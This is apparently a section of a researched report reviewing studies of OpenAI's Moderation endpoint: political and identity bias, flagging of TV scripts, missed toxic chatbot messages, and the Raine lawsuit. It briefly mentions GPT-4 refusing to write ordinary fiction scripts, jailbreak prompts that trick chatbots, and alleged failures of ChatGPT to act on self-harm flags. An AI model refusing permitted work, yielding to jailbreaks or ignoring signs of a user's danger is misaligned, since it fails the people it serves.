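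### Was the bias deliberate?

Brian Chau, a mathematician and software engineer, had already argued in UnHerd on 20 December 2022 that OpenAI's policies caused political bias in its products. Chau pointed to the synthetic templates, in which "[subject] is selfish" counted as hateful if the subject was a demographic group. National surveys find differences in how selfish people consider themselves, so Chau expected the classifier to treat true statements about such differences as hate. Chau blamed outside pressure, especially discrimination law, and did not accuse the paper's authors of partisanship.

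According to the paper, OpenAI added the templates because an early classifier had treated a group's name alone as hateful. OpenAI wanted to flag fewer innocent mentions of groups, which is almost the opposite of what Chau feared.

Chau was right that the labels reflect a policy decision. Someone at OpenAI decided that calling a demographic group selfish is hateful, and the templates make no exception for claims backed by evidence. But the taxonomy allows neutral statements about groups and hateful statements quoted for comment, so a report of survey results should pass. The classifier may still wrongly flag such a report. This would be easy to check, but Chau presented no such test.

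The templates could have created a bias in another way. Rozado's sentences pair a group with an insulting adjective and closely resemble the templates. If OpenAI filled the templates with "Latinos" but never with "Republicans", the classifier would have learned to score the two differently, and Rozado's ranking would partly reflect OpenAI's list of groups. The paper calls the template data balanced but names hardly any of the groups in it. Deliberate choices may therefore explain some of the ranking, but the paper gives no evidence that OpenAI intended the gaps.

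### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared OpenAI's endpoint with six other systems: Perspective and a moderation endpoint from the French company Mistral, plus four general-purpose language models that they asked to rate each sentence. For OpenAI's endpoint, they tested a newer model, omni-moderation-latest. They published the results in summer 2025 but did not say when they ran the tests.

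They constructed more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. A typical hateful one began with "all" or "some", named a group and made a hostile claim, such as that its members were criminals. Most of these sentences then added an incitement, from a call for protest to one for extermination. About 380,000 other sentences were positive or neutral.

OpenAI's endpoint gave the hateful sentences an average score somewhere between 0.58 and 0.71, near the middle of the seven systems. Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.94 and Perspective 0.51. OpenAI's scores were the most spread out. The middle half of them spanned 0.75, compared with 0.01 for Mistral's. Fasching and Lelkes interpret the spread as inconsistency. However, their hateful sentences range from "Some [group] are too sensitive" to demands for mass murder, and a classifier that distinguishes between them should produce a wide range of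 scores. Mistral's endpoint was consistent mainly because it rated nearly everything as extreme.

OpenAI's endpoint appeared to flag sentences about every group at the same threshold, about 0.40, so any bias must lie in the scores. Hateful sentences about Christians scored 0.81 on average, while the same sentences about "woke people" scored 0.42, the lowest that any of the seven systems gave that group. These scores fit poorly with the view that OpenAI's moderation simply favours the left, although they compare a religion with a loose political label.

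The newer model also seemed to rely less on group names. Its scores for positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members averaged 0.03, while Mistral's endpoint gave such sentences more than 0.99. When a positive sentence contained a slur for Black people, OpenAI's scores stayed between 0.02 and 0.14, while those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were above 0.85. Low scores would help people who reclaim a slur, but they would also let through a racist's sentence such as "All [slur] are great people".

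Equal treatment makes little sense as a standard for all 125 groups, because they include Nazis, racists and people who oppose vaccines. Few people would want "All Nazis are evil" to score the same as the sentence about Jews. The study also cannot establish which system is right, because it has no human labels. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the systems with human judgments.

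### A less favourable comparison

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, reached a much worse verdict on OpenAI. They compared text-moderation-007 with Perspective and services from Google and Clarifai, and found OpenAI's the least fair. They used real comments that mentioned a gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, along with 1,147 Reddit comments that they had labelled as left- or right-leaning. The paper is dated January 2025 and gives no test date.

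Their main measure was demographic parity, which compares how often a classifier flags comments about two sets of people:

demographic parity gap = | share of minority-group comments flagged − share of majority-group comments flagged |

OpenAI's gap, where zero counts as perfectly fair, was 0.033 for disability, 0.051 for ethnicity, 0.074 for gender and 0.132 for sexual orientation. The last figure means that flag rates differed by 13 percentage points between comments about heterosexual people and comments about everyone else. OpenAI also ranked last on a second measure, which covered only comments with a negative attitude to the group. The researchers also found OpenAI's classifier the least robust of the four to small changes in wording.

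Demographic parity is a weak test of fairness here because it ignores what the comments say. If 30 of 100 comments about gay people and 10 of 100 about straight people were abusive, a classifier that made no mistakes would have a gap of 0.20, while one that flagged comments at random would have a gap near zero. Achara and Chhabra used random flagging as their example of a fair classifier, and Google's service came closest to it. In the tests by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's service was the least accurate on Civil Comments, where it flagged 58% of the acceptable text. The second measure only reduces the problem, since a negative comment may be anything from mild criticism to a threat.

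### Why the results conflict

Rozado's findings are compatible with those of Hartmann and colleagues. Rozado tested no other company's service, so OpenAI's classifier could have had large gaps in 2023 while its rivals had larger ones. The tests also differed in content, since Rozado used insults and included political groups, while Hartmann and colleagues left politics out and found the clearest differences in sentences that were not hateful.

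The disagreement with Achara and Chhabra is more direct, because both teams compared OpenAI with Perspective and Google. But one team changed a single word, while the other compared different comments by different people. Achara and Chhabra also counted a comment as unsafe if OpenAI flagged it in any category, including sexual content. This may account for part of OpenAI's largest gap, because comments about sexual orientation are more likely to mention sex. They used OpenAI's own flags but set a threshold of 0.5 for the other two services. When they raised it to 0.7, Perspective became fairer and Google's service less fair, so the ranking depends partly on a threshold that each developer can change.

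Changes to the model may matter too, but these studies cannot measure their effect. Christians ranked in the middle of Rozado's 2023 list but scored high on the newer model in 2025. OpenAI may have changed how the model treats religion, or the calls for violence that Fasching and Lelkes added may have raised the score.

The neutral sentence pairs are the best evidence on whether OpenAI's classifier was more biased than its competitors, because they hold the wording constant and use sentences that should all score low. They suggest that in 2024 it was probably less biased than the other four services against the groups tested. They don't show the same for political groups, or for insults, where people disagree about what equal treatment requires.

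## Tests on stories and conversations, and the later versions

OpenAI built the endpoint mainly to check what people write to language models and what the models write back. Short social media posts are a poor substitute for either as test data. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *ToxicChat* that people on social media usually state their views, while chatbot users ask questions or give instructions. A polite request can be for something abusive. A story is usually much longer than a post, and it can contain a murder and still be acceptable.

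### Television scripts

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, tested the endpoint's text-moderation-006 model on popular fiction. They collected 3,309 synopses from IMDb and Wikipedia, covering 1,392 first-season episodes of 100 popular US television shows. They replaced most of the names with placeholders such as "Character A", so that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be less likely to recall the real episodes. GPT-3.5 then wrote two scripts from each synopsis and GPT-4 wrote one. They also found 81 real scripts. They sent each generated script to the endpoint 20 times and each real one 60 times, because the same text could get slightly different scores.

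The endpoint flagged 18.6% of the GPT-3.5 scripts, 17.2% of the GPT-4 scripts and 69.1% of the real ones. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, which means only that a show may be unsuitable for younger children. Length may explain much of the gap between real and generated scripts. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while generated ones averaged under 600 in a pilot study, so a real script had far more room for a violent scene. The language models may also have toned the stories down. The endpoint flagged prompts containing the longest synopses more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, and GPT-4 sometimes refused to write a script.

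Violence scores were by far the highest. *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow* had the largest shares of flagged GPT-3.5 scripts, all above 45%. The researchers estimated that, with age rating and the other genres held constant, drama, animation, science fiction and horror were each associated with an increase of 22 to 26 percentage points in the chance of a flag. The increase was 17 points for crime, 12 for fantasy and 9 for thrillers, while mystery was associated with a decrease of 8. Animation scored high for harassment, probably because the list included *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*.

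Most of these flags are correct under OpenAI's definition. The violence category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, and Markov and colleagues had conceded that this would catch harmless fiction. The study therefore measures how much OpenAI's definition differs from American television's standards for what is suitable for teenagers.

Mahomed and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that ChatGPT would block much of popular television. When they tried ChatGPT itself in late 2023, some violations produced an orange warning that left the text visible, and others produced a red notice that hid it. The endpoint's flags do not distinguish between the two, so the flag rates do not show how many scripts ChatGPT would have hidden. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* does describe a case of blocking, in which ChatGPT refused to write a script from a *Game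 of Thrones* summary and displayed a red warning.

### Stories about different groups

Three of the same researchers then worked on a larger audit, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether moderation suppresses stories about some groups more than others. It compared OpenAI's endpoint with Perspective, Google's moderation service, and two language models used as moderators (Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama Guard 2). The first version of the paper (2024) lists OpenAI's model as 007, the last one before the 2024 upgrade.

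They tested 543,859 short posts and comments and 23,722 mostly longer texts. They call the second set generative AI data, but most of it consists of film and television summaries from Wikipedia and other websites, and the rest is OpenAI's 2022 test set. A summary counted as acceptable if the film or episode was rated PG-13, TV-14 or milder. For each of nine groups, the researchers calculated:

speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group ÷ false positive rate for all texts

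A value of 2 means the system wrongly flags acceptable text about the group twice as often as acceptable text in general. The table gives the values for OpenAI's flags.

| Texts about | Short posts | Summaries and OpenAI's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | 4.35 |
| White people | 2.04 | 1.75 |
| Women | 1.65 | 2.95 |
| Men | 1.59 | 5.05 |
| Non-white people | 1.35 | 2.95 |
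| LGBT people | 1.35 | 1.64 |
| Christians | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| Straight people | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| Disability | 0.72 | 2.88 |

Nearly every group can have a ratio above 1 because the overall rate includes texts that aren't about any group. That rate was about 20% for the short posts and 3% for the longer texts. The endpoint therefore flagged about 44% of acceptable short posts about non-Christian religions, but only about 15% of acceptable longer texts about men, even though the ratio for men was higher.

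The figure for men also partly reflects how the researchers assembled the data. Nearly half of the longer texts about men come from OpenAI's test set, which makes up only about 7% of the second set. The published counts imply that the endpoint wrongly flagged about 14% of acceptable texts in OpenAI's test set, compared with 3% in the second set as a whole, so texts about men would have had a high ratio even if the endpoint had ignored gender.

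The systems wrongly flagged text about different groups for different reasons. Compared with other text, they were more likely to flag text about disability for self-harm, text about gay or straight people for sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions for hate. Proebsting and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes and learned associations. But their disability group includes depression and post-traumatic stress, so some of the self-harm flags may be due to films about depression that mention suicide. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the flags to the group names alone because the plots also differ.

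One of their datasets avoids this problem because it puts different group names into the same short phrases, such as "hug gay" and "hug male". OpenAI's endpoint produced almost no false positives on it for most groups, probably because OpenAI had trained it on similar templates. LGBT terms were the main exception, with a ratio of 3.59, but that reflects 79 wrong flags on about 7,400 phrases, or 1%.

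The researchers also read 50 of OpenAI's false positives from each set. Of the short posts, 42 concerned politics and 23 expressed bias against a named group, so a moderator might reasonably have flagged some of them. Of the longer texts, 29 contained violence and 25 contained sexual content. This fits the television study and suggests that many of the wrong flags on fiction have little to do with identity.

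### Messages to chatbots

Lin and colleagues found the opposite problem in 10,166 opening messages that people sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in March and April 2023. About 7% of the messages were toxic. When OpenAI's endpoint flagged a message, it was right 84.3% of the time (its precision), but it caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages (its recall). Perspective caught 2.7%.

The endpoint also caught only 10.5% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. That is a less serious failing, because the endpoint has no category for jailbreaks. The low overall recall may partly reflect different definitions, since the labels followed an academic definition of offensive language instead of OpenAI's taxonomy. Lin and colleagues also used the endpoint's built-in thresholds. In a trial, they found that higher scores from moderation services generally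 went with a higher likelihood of toxicity, so a lower threshold would have caught more.

A small language model trained on about half of the Vicuna messages did much better, with a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 68.7% on the rest. The same model trained on Jigsaw's comments had a recall of only 19.0%. OpenAI had seen a similar gain when it trained its classifier on text from its own API. But the GPT-3 traffic of 2022 may not have represented well how people were using chatbots by 2023.

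Low recall would also affect research that uses the endpoint to measure toxicity. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of shared chatbot conversations, reports that the endpoint classified 2.9% of user messages as toxic. A second classifier, Detoxify, gave substantially different rates. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell which was closer to the true rate, but if the endpoint still misses many toxic messages, 2.9% is too low.

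The best available test of the current model on conversations is small. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran omni-moderation-latest on 258 transcripts of counselling between people to study how moderation would affect therapy chatbots. They were concerned that it would block necessary discussion of subjects such as suicide. Instead, the endpoint flagged very little. Its recall, the share of harmful cases caught, was 0.086. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases passed, was 0.526, and guessing would give 0.5.

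This is weak evidence about the endpoint's general quality. The recall figures for all four systems in the study are multiples of 1/35, so there may have been as few as 35 harmful cases, of which the endpoint would have caught three. The paper is also inconsistent about what the systems were supposed to detect, describing it sometimes as content in OpenAI's categories and sometimes as toxic or inappropriate replies by therapists. The endpoint has no category for bad counselling. The study does support a warning to developers of therapy chatbots that they cannot rely on the endpoint to recognize harmful advice.

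### When a system detects harm and the conversation continues

The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, raises the separate problem of what happens after a system detects harm. It concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint, quoted by Tech Policy Press, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Fortune (2025) reports the allegation that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that even after Raine disclosed a suicide attempt, ChatGPT neither ended the session nor started an emergency protocol.

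OpenAI told the court that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said that Raine had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using the product.

It is unclear whether the public Moderation endpoint or an internal system flagged the messages. If the alleged counts are right, OpenAI already had hundreds of flags, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem. The dispute is about what OpenAI should have done with the flags. A score does not determine whether to show a helpline number, end the conversation or alert a person. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so a rule triggered only by a very high score in one message would have missed most of them.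 A rule based on the number of flags over several months might have worked better.

### What OpenAI has changed

In September 2024, OpenAI replaced the endpoint's model with omni-moderation-latest, which it built on GPT-4o. The clearest improvement is in languages other than English, which had made up only about 5% of the original training text. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports a 42% improvement on an internal test of 40 languages, with gains in 98% of them. In ten languages, including Spanish, Chinese and English, the new model did better than the old one had in English.

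The largest gain was in Telugu, where the new model scored 6.4 times as high as the old one. OpenAI measured performance by AUPRC, which cannot exceed 1, so the old model must have scored below about 0.16 in Telugu. The figures come from OpenAI's private test set, and the outside studies described here used English text.

OpenAI also calibrated the scores so that about 80% of texts scoring 0.8 should violate the policy. This addresses a problem developers had with the older model. Mahomed and colleagues had found that it flagged violence at about 0.62 but harassment at about 0.42, so equal scores did not mean equal risk. Thresholds also changed between versions, and Proebsting and colleagues later put the violence threshold at 0.58. OpenAI said calibration would make scores more consistent across future models, but as of November 2026 it warns developers in its documentation that they may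 need to adjust their thresholds when the model changes. None of these outside studies tested the calibration.

The endpoint now has 13 categories, up from seven at launch. Two of them, added in 2024, cover advice on committing illegal or violent acts, such as "how to shoplift". They suit chatbots better than the original list did, because a request for such advice may contain no offensive language. They might catch some requests for malware, but medical spam and political manipulation still have no category.

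The documentation also now lists the traits that the hate category protects, including race, gender, religion, sexual orientation and disability. Political affiliation is not among them, so abuse of Republicans or Democrats should count as harassment. The list clarifies a policy that Markov and colleagues had left vague, but it does not show that the model applies the policy. Fasching and Lelkes tested the newer model for bias, with mixed results. Hartmann and colleagues tested their neutral sentence pairs only on the older model.

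The 2024 model can check images for violence, self-harm and sexual content. The category for sexual content involving minors still covers only text, and OpenAI tells developers never to send suspected child abuse images to the general model. Approved organizations can use a separate classifier for such images. When the endpoint receives an image without text, it returns a score of 0 for every text-only category, which a careless developer could mistake for a finding that the image is safe.

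Developers can now request moderation scores for both the user's input and the model's output in the same call that generates the response. This makes checking easier but does not stop the model from writing harmful text. The scores arrive only when the response is complete, so an application that streams text may show a harmful passage before it is scored. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject, and advises developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

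The treatment of fiction has changed least. The current model still has no separate category for fictional violence, and OpenAI's example of image moderation, a frame from a war film, scores above 0.8 for violence. The television results come from the older models, so the current model may flag more or fewer scripts.
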